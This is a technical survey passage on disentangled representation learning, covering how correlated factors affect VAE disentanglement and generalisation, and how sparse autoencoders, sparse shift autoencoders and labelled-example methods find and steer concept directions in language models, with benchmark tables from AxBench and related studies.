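*CausalVerse* (2025) tested several methods on simulated physical scenes, such as a ball on a slope, without adjusting the scenes to suit any method. A multi-view method had an average MCC of 0.40 and a contrastive one 0.43, compared with 0.99 for a network trained on the true factors. The first two methods had average R² values of 0.84 and 0.97, so their codes contained most of the information about the factors but did not separate them. Both methods aim only to recover blocks of variables, which explains part of the low MCC. Among the methods trained without factor labels, the one with the highest MCC was designed to separate individual variables.

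The scores also rest on assumptions. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that each of the usual measures, including MCC, R² and DCI, fails in at least one common test setting. Klindt and colleagues had already found two such cases on dSprites. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, but the dataset records a different angle, so a code that tracks the visible orientation perfectly gets a low MCC. Their model also separated the three shapes more clearly than PCL did but had a lower correlation for shape, because it ordered them differently from the labels, whose order is arbitrary.

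## Tests on factors that occur together

In most real datasets, unlike the standard image sets, the factors do not vary independently. Tall people usually have long feet, and a robot's finger cannot be where the cube is. A useful code would still represent height and foot length separately, for example to show how a tall person would look with small feet. The usual VAE prior makes this harder because it assumes independent latent variables.

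### Foot length and height

Let foot length f and height h be standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8. A perfectly disentangled VAE has one latent variable for each. Because its prior makes them independent, it generates tall people with tiny feet far too often. Its average log-probability therefore falls short of the best possible value by at least −½ log(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 nats per photograph. A mixed code avoids this loss:

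$$z_1=\frac{f+h}{\sqrt{3.6}},\qquad z_2=\frac{f-h}{\sqrt{0.4}}$$

Here z₁ measures overall size and z₂ measures foot length relative to height. Both have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so they match the prior exactly. This mixed code fits the data better than the true code when the factors are correlated, whereas a rotated code fits only as well as the true one when they are independent.

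*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that a model whose code has one coordinate per factor cannot exactly match the distribution of real images when the factors are dependent. The proof assumes that the model gets the image-forming process right and that a smooth, invertible map can turn the factors into the independent variables of the prior. The KL divergence between real and generated images then equals the divergence between the real distribution of the factors and the one the model implies. This divergence cannot be zero, because a code with one coordinate per factor implies independent factors.

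The theorem concerns only the likelihood, so a method's regulariser or network might still favour the disentangled code strongly enough to offset its half-nat disadvantage in likelihood.

### Four thousand models on correlated images

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on unevenly sampled versions of Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D. In each version, they chose two factors, rescaled them to the same range, and made pairs of values less likely the further they lay from the diagonal, where the two values are equal. The probability falls with distance along a bell curve with standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.2, the smallest value of one factor combined with the largest of the other is about 270,000 times less likely than a pair on the diagonal. At σ = 0.7, it is only 2.8 times less likely. All other factors remained independent.

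Of these models, 2,880 learned without supervision, using the same six methods as the 2019 study. Träuble and colleagues measured how important each latent variable was for predicting each factor, then discarded links below a gradually rising threshold. The entanglement score of two factors is the threshold at which they no longer share a latent variable, so a high score means they are hard to separate. The table shows averages over 180 models.

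| Image set | Correlated factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Object size, viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Shapes3D | Object colour, object size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
| Shapes3D | Object colour, viewing angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.10 |
| dSprites | Orientation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
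| MPI3D | Two arm angles | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

On Shapes3D, models trained with a strong correlation between size and angle clearly mixed the two factors. In the model with the highest DCI score at σ = 0.2, one latent variable changed size and angle together and another changed them in opposite directions, as in the foot-length example. The effect was slight on dSprites and MPI3D, probably because unsupervised models mix many factors on those datasets even without the correlation.

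The usual disentanglement scores, calculated over all factors, showed no clear trend as the correlation grew. Only DCI restricted to the two correlated factors revealed the problem. Predictions of one correlated factor also depended more and more on the other, which would be unfair if the other were a protected attribute such as sex. A good overall score therefore did not guarantee fair predictions in this study. Earlier fairness tests had used independent factors.

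### Repair with pairs or with labels

Träuble and colleagues then trained the adaptive Group VAE on pairs of images that differ in one factor. If that factor was one of the two correlated factors, they drew its new value from those that usually occur with the other factor's value, so the pairs preserved the correlation. The models disentangled the factors much better at every correlation strength, often with a perfect DCI score, and their predictions became much fairer.

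The foot-length example suggests why. Increasing f by one unit while holding h fixed moves z₂ by 1.58 but z₁ by only 0.53. If the encoder gives both the same variance, the KL divergence for z₁ is a ninth of that for z₂, so the algorithm treats z₁ as shared and averages it. The resulting reconstruction error can outweigh the mixed code's advantage under the prior.

Another 1,020 models used pairs in which an experimenter could set a factor freely, and gave similar results. However, all the experiments with pairs used Shapes3D, where the adaptive method had done best when the factors were independent, so they do not show that pairs would repair the code for photographs such as those in SmallNORB, where the same method had gained almost nothing.

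Labels can also correct a model after training. Decision trees trained on a few labelled images identify the two latent variables that matter most for the correlated factors. A linear regression then predicts both factors from these variables, and its predictions replace the two variables in the code. For size and angle at σ = 0.4, 100 labelled images lowered the entanglement score from 0.26 to 0.10, close to the 0.08 of the other pairs. At σ = 0.2, they lowered it from 0.38 to 0.17, and it was still 0.15 with 10,000 labels.

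The regression fails if the model has spread the correlated factors over more than two variables, or if a factor such as colour has no natural order. A small neural network using 1,000 labelled images lowered the score for colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16, and for colour and angle from 0.25 to 0.20. Träuble and colleagues drew these images evenly from all combinations, including those that the correlation makes rare. Someone with a real dataset would first have to find enough examples of the rare combinations, such as tall people with small feet.

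### Combinations missing from training

A code might help with rare combinations even if it mixes the factors. Träuble and colleagues gave their best-scoring Shapes3D model images with combinations of size and angle that had practically zero probability in training. The model reconstructed the images correctly, and the codes it gave them extended the regular grid formed by the codes of the training images. The evidence is pictures from a few selected models, and the training images became rarer only gradually towards these combinations.

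In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) removed whole blocks of factor-value combinations from the training data. They trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites and Shapes3D, using three random seeds for each setting, and reported the most disentangled run. They also trained a decoder that took the true factor values as input, so its code was perfectly disentangled.

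| Test | Removed from the training images | Reconstruction of the removed images |
|---|---|---|
| One combination | Ellipses in one size range and one corner, at a third of the orientations (one of 243 blocks) | Successful for all models |
| A range of combinations | Every square in the right half of the image | Failed for all models |
| New values | Every shape in the right half of the image | Failed for all models |

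The outcome on Shapes3D was nearly the same. On both image sets, the degree of disentanglement did not affect whether models succeeded, only how they failed. Models with mixed codes drew a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones drew a different shape that they had seen there in training. The decoder given the true factor values had a lower average error but also failed to draw the missing combinations.

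Some successes on Shapes3D suggest how the models managed the easy test. Their training data contained no oblong objects in colours from cyan onwards. They sometimes generated a cyan one correctly, since cyan is close to the green they were trained on, but did worse on magenta. Montero and colleagues conclude that the models interpolate between similar images and do not recombine factors.

Plain reconstruction may do little to make a network learn how factors combine, so Montero and colleagues also tried a harder task on dSprites. The network received two images and an instruction such as "shape", and had to redraw the first image with the shape of the second. It learned well-separated codes with an ordinary KL weight of β = 1, scoring 0.96 in the one-combination test, 0.71 in the range test and 0.82 in the new-values test (1 is perfect). Its loss on the images removed from training was 14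 in the one-combination test, lower than its training loss, but 346 against 50 in training in the range test and about 19,000 against 32 in the new-values test.

The decoder failed even when given the true factors, so decoding is at least part of the problem. A follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), examines whether encoders infer the right factors for unseen combinations and only the decoders fail. It cites earlier evidence for this, but from a simple dataset with two factors. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) tests the codes without a decoder, by training neural networks on them to recognise shape and size. Accuracy on unseen combinations was often no better than guessing, though the same networks did well on randomly chosen test images. A linear classifier did even worse, so the networks' capacity to learn a false link between shape and size probably does not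 explain the failure.

*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the relationship between disentanglement and combinatorial generalisation as unclear, and identifies interacting factors as the hard case. Rotation and shape interact, for example, because the pixels that a rotation changes depend on the shape.

### A robot finger in simulation and in photographs

Disentanglement may help a predictor that takes the code as input more than a decoder that generates images from it. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, using a robot finger that pushes a cube around a bowl-shaped stage. The factors are three joint angles, the cube's two position coordinates, its rotation and its colour. They are partly correlated because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor. The data are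 one million simulated images of 128 × 128 pixels and 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot.

The small networks of earlier studies could not capture all seven factors, so Dittadi and colleagues built deeper ones with 16.3 million parameters. They trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half without supervision and half on pairs that differed in one factor. Only models trained on pairs separated the factors fully, and 29% of them had a DCI score above 0.99. Because the variables in such a model's code are independent, changing one at a time can produce impossible combinations, such as the finger passing through the cube. As in earlier work on pairs, the well-disentangled models could be identified without labels from their reconstruction loss and ELBO.

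The encoders saw cubes in eight of twelve colours. Dittadi and colleagues then trained predictors to read the other factors from the code, and tested them under several kinds of shift:

- The predictor learned from some of the eight colours, in one test only red, and was tested on the rest. The encoder had seen every colour.
- The test images showed the four colours that neither the encoder nor the predictor had seen.
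- The test images were the real photographs, with no further training.

When the colours were new only to the predictor, higher disentanglement scores correlated with lower errors. The correlation was strong for predictors made of decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and so benefit when each coordinate holds one factor. It was mild for neural networks, which can separate factors that are mixed across coordinates. The correlation was weaker when the colours were new to the encoder, and it almost disappeared on the real photographs.

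Training with noise helped more than disentanglement when the encoder was given unfamiliar images. Half of the models had trained on images with added random noise, including blurry patches that roughly imitated the lighting in the photographs. This greatly reduced errors on new colours and real photographs but made no difference when the encoder had already seen the colours. With noise in training, the predictors located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% of the range on each axis. Because Dittadi and colleagues designed the patches by looking at real images, the benefit comes partly from knowing what the target images look like.

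### Independence against alignment

In *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning*, Łazęcka and Szczurek (2026) address whether correlated factors should have correlated latent variables. They answer this for linear transformations of a code when every example has a measured value for each factor. They define alignment as the sum of the correlations between each latent variable and its own factor, and find the transformation that maximises it under different constraints.

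For foot length and height, with a correlation of 0.8 and a code that contains both exactly, their formulas give the following correlations.

| Constraint on the latent variables | With own factor | With the other factor | Between the latent variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of 1 only | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Halfway to uncorrelated | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Uncorrelated with each other | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |
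| Uncorrelated with the other factor | 0.60 | 0 | −0.80 |

Only the solution in the top row reproduces the two factors. Making the latent variables uncorrelated leaves each with some information about the wrong factor, and removing that information lowers alignment far more. Łazęcka and Szczurek prove that alignment never rises from one row to the next. Part of the proof is that adding a constraint cannot raise a maximum. If the factors in this example are uncorrelated, the four solutions are the same.

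They built the transformations into a linear model called informed factor analysis and tested it on "multi-omics" data (measurements of messenger RNA, microRNA and proteins) from 150 breast cancer patients. The factors were indicators for three tumour subtypes, which are negatively correlated because each patient has only one. As in the theorem, relaxing the independence requirement linked the latent variables more strongly to the subtypes. The latent variables explained the least variation in the measurements when they were independent. The latent variables of an earlier method, SOFA, were less strongly linked to the subtypes, even at its most favourable setting.

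On simulated data with strongly correlated factors, the best code depended on the score used. DCI disentanglement rose as Łazęcka and Szczurek relaxed the independence constraint, whereas the SAP score was higher for nearly independent variables. They measured alignment, independence and explained variation but did not test the codes on a separate task, such as predicting how patients fare, so their results cannot show which score is the better guide.

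### Correlations inside a category

Two factors can also be linked through unlabelled differences. In motion-sensor recordings, two people may walk equally often, but one mostly strolls and the other mostly walks briskly. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, call this a hidden correlation, and call the unlabelled ways of walking "modes". Brisk walking resembles running, so a classifier may learn to use the person's identity to tell walking from running, and then fail when the person who usually strolls walks briskly.

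An earlier remedy for correlated labels makes the codes for activity and person independent among examples of the same activity. This loses information when there are hidden correlations. Suppose two people each contribute half the "walking" recordings, and half of all these recordings are strolls, but one person accounts for three quarters of the strolls. If one code captured whether a recording was a stroll and the other captured the person, the codes would be dependent, so making them independent removes information from at least one of them.

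Independence within each mode avoids the problem, but the modes have no labels. Hu and Chen's method, CoDID, therefore alternates between clustering the codes to find modes and making the codes independent within each cluster. If a cluster still mixes strolls and brisk walks, errors can reinforce each other. CoDID counters this by weighting the artificial code pairs that model independence. In the example, independence would give every combination of mode and person a share of 25%, but the real shares are 37.5% and 12.5%, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 restore the real shares. CoDID learns the weights by checking whether the codes still predict the activity after a training step. It also uses the weights to decide which clusters to split.

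The table gives accuracy in per cent. For the image sets, Hu and Chen reversed the training correlations at test time. The other tests used people or operating conditions absent from training.

| Data and property predicted | No disentangling | Independence within each label | Best competing method | CoDID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, odd or even | 79.2 | 58.5 | 81.7 | 85.2 |
| Coloured clothing, style | 77.8 | 61.8 | 79.3 | 84.1 |
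| Dogs, working or pet | 55.6 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 68.3 |
| UCI-HAR sensors, activity | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
| RealWorld sensors, activity | 64.6 | 65.4 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| HHAR sensors, activity | 80.8 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 88.4 |
| Machines, type of fault | 72.7 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 90.7 |

Enforcing independence within each label did worse than no disentangling on four of the seven datasets, and much worse on digits and clothing. CoDID beat the best competitor by an average of 7.8 percentage points. Coordination between its two parts matters, because repeated clustering without the learned weights usually gave lower accuracy than clustering once and keeping the result.

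CoDID needs activity and person labels on every training example, and only the modes are unlabelled. In the main comparison, Hu and Chen measure disentanglement by accuracy under a changed correlation, arguing that only separated codes can predict reliably there. The table therefore shows that their kind of training improves accuracy, but not that a higher disentanglement score would have predicted the gain.

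## Paired texts and labelled concepts in language models

A language model turns each token of a text (a word or part of a word) into a vector and updates that vector layer by layer. These vectors, called activations, have coordinates with no assigned meaning, like the latent variables of an unsupervised VAE. Researchers search the activations for directions that correspond to concepts, this literature's name for factors of variation. They could use a direction for French, for example, to detect French text or to steer the model, which means adding the direction to its activations to push it to write French. The ambiguity of unsupervised disentanglement also applies here, because rotating the activations leaves the model's output unchanged if the next layer undoes the rotation.

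### The sparse autoencoder

Single coordinates rarely match single concepts, probably because a model represents far more concepts than it has coordinates. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) therefore describes an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the model and its loss as

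$$z=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\|h-\hat h\|^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(z)$$

The vector z has many more entries than h. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The function σ sets most entries to zero and keeps the rest non-negative. In the original SAE, σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and training penalises the sum of the entries (the L1 penalty). A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest entries and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature.

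Sparsity partly solves the rotation problem, as SlowVAE's penalty on changes between frames did for video. Suppose French and politeness have perpendicular directions of length 1. For a text that is French but not polite, rotating the dictionary by 45 degrees raises the penalised sum of absolute coefficients from 1 to 1.41.

For a text that is both French and polite, however, sparsity favours the wrong dictionary, because a single "polite French" feature describes the text with one entry of 1.41, while the true dictionary uses two entries of 1. An SAE with thousands of spare features can learn separate directions for "French", "polite" and "polite French" and describe every text with one entry, but this splits the concept "French" between two features.

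### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on activations from Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs processed the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired each feature of one SAE with a feature of the other to maximize average similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

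The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even among nine seeds, about 35% of one SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Agreement fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

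Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and looked for a close match to each feature in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table compares several kinds of SAE on the same layer.

| Kind of SAE | Features active per token | Variance of activations explained | Stable features (%) | Unstable features (%) |
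|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.83 | 81 | 0.3 |
| TopK | 32 | 0.86 | 62 | 5 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.89 | 52 | 10 |
| TopK | 80 | 0.90 | 50 | 12 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.90 | 60 | 4 |

The L1 penalty gave the most reproducible features and the worst reconstruction. In TopK SAEs, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens, so more training did not eliminate them. But removing them harmed reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable features, and they mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

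The unstable features of one run together also span nearly the same subspace as those of another run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 80 unrelated directions and 20 that all lie in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of axes within the plane describe the data about equally well, and runs with different seeds learn different sets. The experiment shows that this mechanism is enough to cause instability, though unstable features in real models may have other causes too.

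Agreement between seeds is evidence only of statistical identifiability, but it is still a useful check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well.

Training dozens of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the stable features takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicts stability from six statistics of a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the method ranks the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% when it uses only how often a feature is active. In the same study, about 64% of features were stable when 64 features were active per token, and almost none were stable when 256 were active.

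### When sparsity determines the dictionary

An SAE is a form of dictionary learning, an older field with its own identifiability theorems. These theorems require directions that are not too similar to one another, so that two different sparse combinations never give nearly the same vector. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether SAE dictionaries meet this condition. It adds that the encoder, a single matrix followed by a threshold, is probably not expressive enough to find the sparsest code, which is a hard problem even with a known dictionary.

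*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes two recent theorems for SAEs. The first guarantees recovery when extremely few features are active and no two directions have a positive inner product. Related concepts, such as French and Italian, plausibly have similar directions, which the second condition excludes. The other theorem guarantees recovery for an approximate loss that is valid only when the features are sparse enough.

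Zheng and colleagues question the linear form. They favour few links between variables and outputs, rather than few active variables, and their theory also covers nonlinear functions. They prove that each variable is identifiable on its own if the pattern of links is varied enough to single it out, which can happen even when most links are present. On images, the penalty on links had improved FactorVAE's DCI scores, but an L1 penalty on the code, the kind SAEs use, left the Shapes3D score at 0.48 and lowered the Cars3D score from 0.14 to 0.11. They ran no tests on language models, so the comparison is only suggestive for SAEs.

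### Learning from the difference between two texts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) use paired data for this problem in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. Their example pair is "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each description expresses five concepts, three of which differ between the two. The method learns from many such pairs, without labels for which concepts changed or how many.

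The method assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts, h = Ac. Subtracting the activations of the two texts then cancels every concept that they share:

$$\Delta h=\tilde h-h=A(\tilde c-c)$$

The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) encodes the difference Δh with a linear map r and decodes it with another linear map q, each with an added constant. Training solves

$$\min_{r,q}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta h-q(r(\Delta h))\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\|r(\Delta h)\|_0\le\beta$$

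where the double bars with subscript 0 count the non-zero entries. The code may therefore use at most β changes per pair on average.

Suppose only language and politeness vary. A third of the pairs change the language, a third change the politeness and a third change both, so the true average is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.33 changes. In a code rotated by 45 degrees, a change in either concept moves both coordinates, so the average is 2. With β = 1.33, the rotated code exceeds the limit. If language and politeness changed together in every pair, both codes would average 2 and the limit would not distinguish them.

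Joshi and colleagues prove that the SSAE recovers the changes in each concept, up to order and scale, under four conditions:

- Activations depend linearly on the concepts.
- The concepts that vary within pairs have linearly independent directions. There can thus be no more of them than the activations have coordinates, typically around a thousand, though the model may represent many others that never vary within a pair.
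- The changes are continuous and, across all pairs, span every direction of the varying concepts.
- For any two varying concepts, some pairs change one and leave the other alone.

The proof also requires the correct β and a code with exactly one coordinate per varying concept. Unlike the theorem for image pairs, it allows concepts to be statistically dependent and the number of changes to differ between pairs, but it needs the linearity assumption. Under these conditions, each column of the decoder q is a steering vector, because adding it to an activation changes one concept.

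Joshi and colleagues suggest that pairs are very easy to obtain because one can draw any two texts from a collection, but this seems too optimistic. Two random sentences from Wikipedia differ in many ways, and the number of concepts that vary across all such pairs could easily exceed a thousand. The published experiments used word lists and existing benchmarks with deliberately contrasting pairs.

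The table gives the MCC between concept labels and coordinates for activations from the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. The middle column shows the best of four ordinary SAEs, including Google's GemmaScope. The linear probe is a classifier trained on the labels.

| Texts | SSAE | Best ordinary SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
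| Words, up to two concepts change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (true and false answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies, gender and profession | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The SSAE's large advantage is on correlated concepts in word lists, where the theory predicts it should help. On real text, it beat the ordinary SAEs by 0.01 to 0.07, and the probe beat it every time. The score for biographies also varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.21).

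To test steering, Joshi and colleagues added the decoder column for a concept to a text's activations and compared the result with the activations of a text in which only that concept had changed. Methods with a higher MCC generally steered more accurately, but enlarging the code beyond the number of varying concepts improved steering while substantially lowering the MCC. The vector for French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects.

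### AxBench

If a user can already name the concept, a few labelled examples may be enough to find its direction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with SAEs on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from automatically written descriptions of GemmaScope's features, so every concept had an SAE feature.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that express it, and another 72 responses without it served as negative examples. The concepts share their negative examples, so the main expense is 36,000 positive ones, at less than $0.00006 each, or about $2 in total. The simplest supervised method, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones:

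$$w=\frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+}h-\frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-}h$$

The inner product of h and w detects the concept, and adding a multiple of w to h steers the model. ReFT-r1, a method from Wu and colleagues, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the positive responses more probable when it is added to h.

The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, instruction following and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. The table shows averages over the four layers.

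| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA (small added weights) | – | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature chosen with the 144 examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Using the labelled examples to choose a feature raised the SAE's detection score from 0.70 to 0.92, so much of its failure at detection came from wrong descriptions, and the dictionary usually did contain a suitable feature. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering was even clearer for the linear probe, which had one of the best detection scores and one of the worst steering scores.

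Detection was also an easy test, because a classifier that only counts words scored 0.91. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tend to focus on single words and miss more abstract concepts.

### Replies to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that better labels also make steering effective. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well this predicted each tag. They excluded rare tags, as well as features with little effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag and tuned the steering strength separately for each pair. They used the labels only after training, much as researchers can use a few labels to choose among trained image models.

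On Gemma-2-9B, the features from several forums steered about as well as the LoRA baseline, scoring roughly 0.6, but worse than prompting. The comparison favours the SAE, because Jørgensen and Hansen started from features that matched some tag well, whereas AxBench fixed the concepts first. They showed that some SAE features steer well, but a user with a particular concept in mind may not find one for it. They also noticed that the automatic judge sometimes gave a concept score of 0 to texts that plainly contained the concept.

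*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by their effect on the model's confidence in its output tokens. This raised steering scores on all three models tested, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, with the smallest relative gain on the largest model. These are small open models from 2024, so neither reply shows how SAEs compare with prompting on the much larger models now in use.

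### Labels during training

Labels can also shape the features. *AlignSAE* (2025) trains an SAE for 100 epochs on reconstruction alone, then for 500 epochs with an added loss that ties reserved features to labelled concepts. The L1 penalty applies only to the remaining free features. Semi-supervised autoencoders for images similarly combine labelled and free coordinates. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) trains a decoder without an encoder, and the labelled concepts determine in advance which entries of each code may be non-zero.

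*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compared TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with SAEs trained on concept labels. Both reconstructed sentence representations well, but the features of the supervised SAEs more reliably separated texts with a concept from texts without it. The test used the same concepts as training, so it provides little evidence about concepts without labels.

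### Side effects of steering

AxBench scores one concept at a time, so it does not measure whether steering towards French also makes a text more polite. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,459 sentences from a grammar, with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how often chosen pairs of concepts occurred together.

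Linear probes recovered the concepts best until the correlation between two concepts reached 0.9. The SSAE was among the best methods trained without concept labels, and its accuracy did not drop even when the two concepts were completely correlated. Most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over several features, and a classifier needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy.

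Mueller and colleagues then steered the feature most correlated with each concept and measured the effect on all the concepts. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the total change in the others, so a score of 1 means the side effects add up to as much as the intended effect. With weakly correlated concepts, the SSAE averaged 0.29 on Pythia-70M and 0.37 on Gemma-2-2B, while a TopK SAE averaged 0.84 and 0.45. The TopK SAE, which has no guarantee, was also more selective when the correlation was 0.9.

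Steering two features at once changed a concept by almost exactly the sum of the two separate changes, so the side effects must come from each feature affecting several concepts by itself, not from interactions between features. One possible reason, which Mueller and colleagues take from earlier work, is that the features that respond to a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output.
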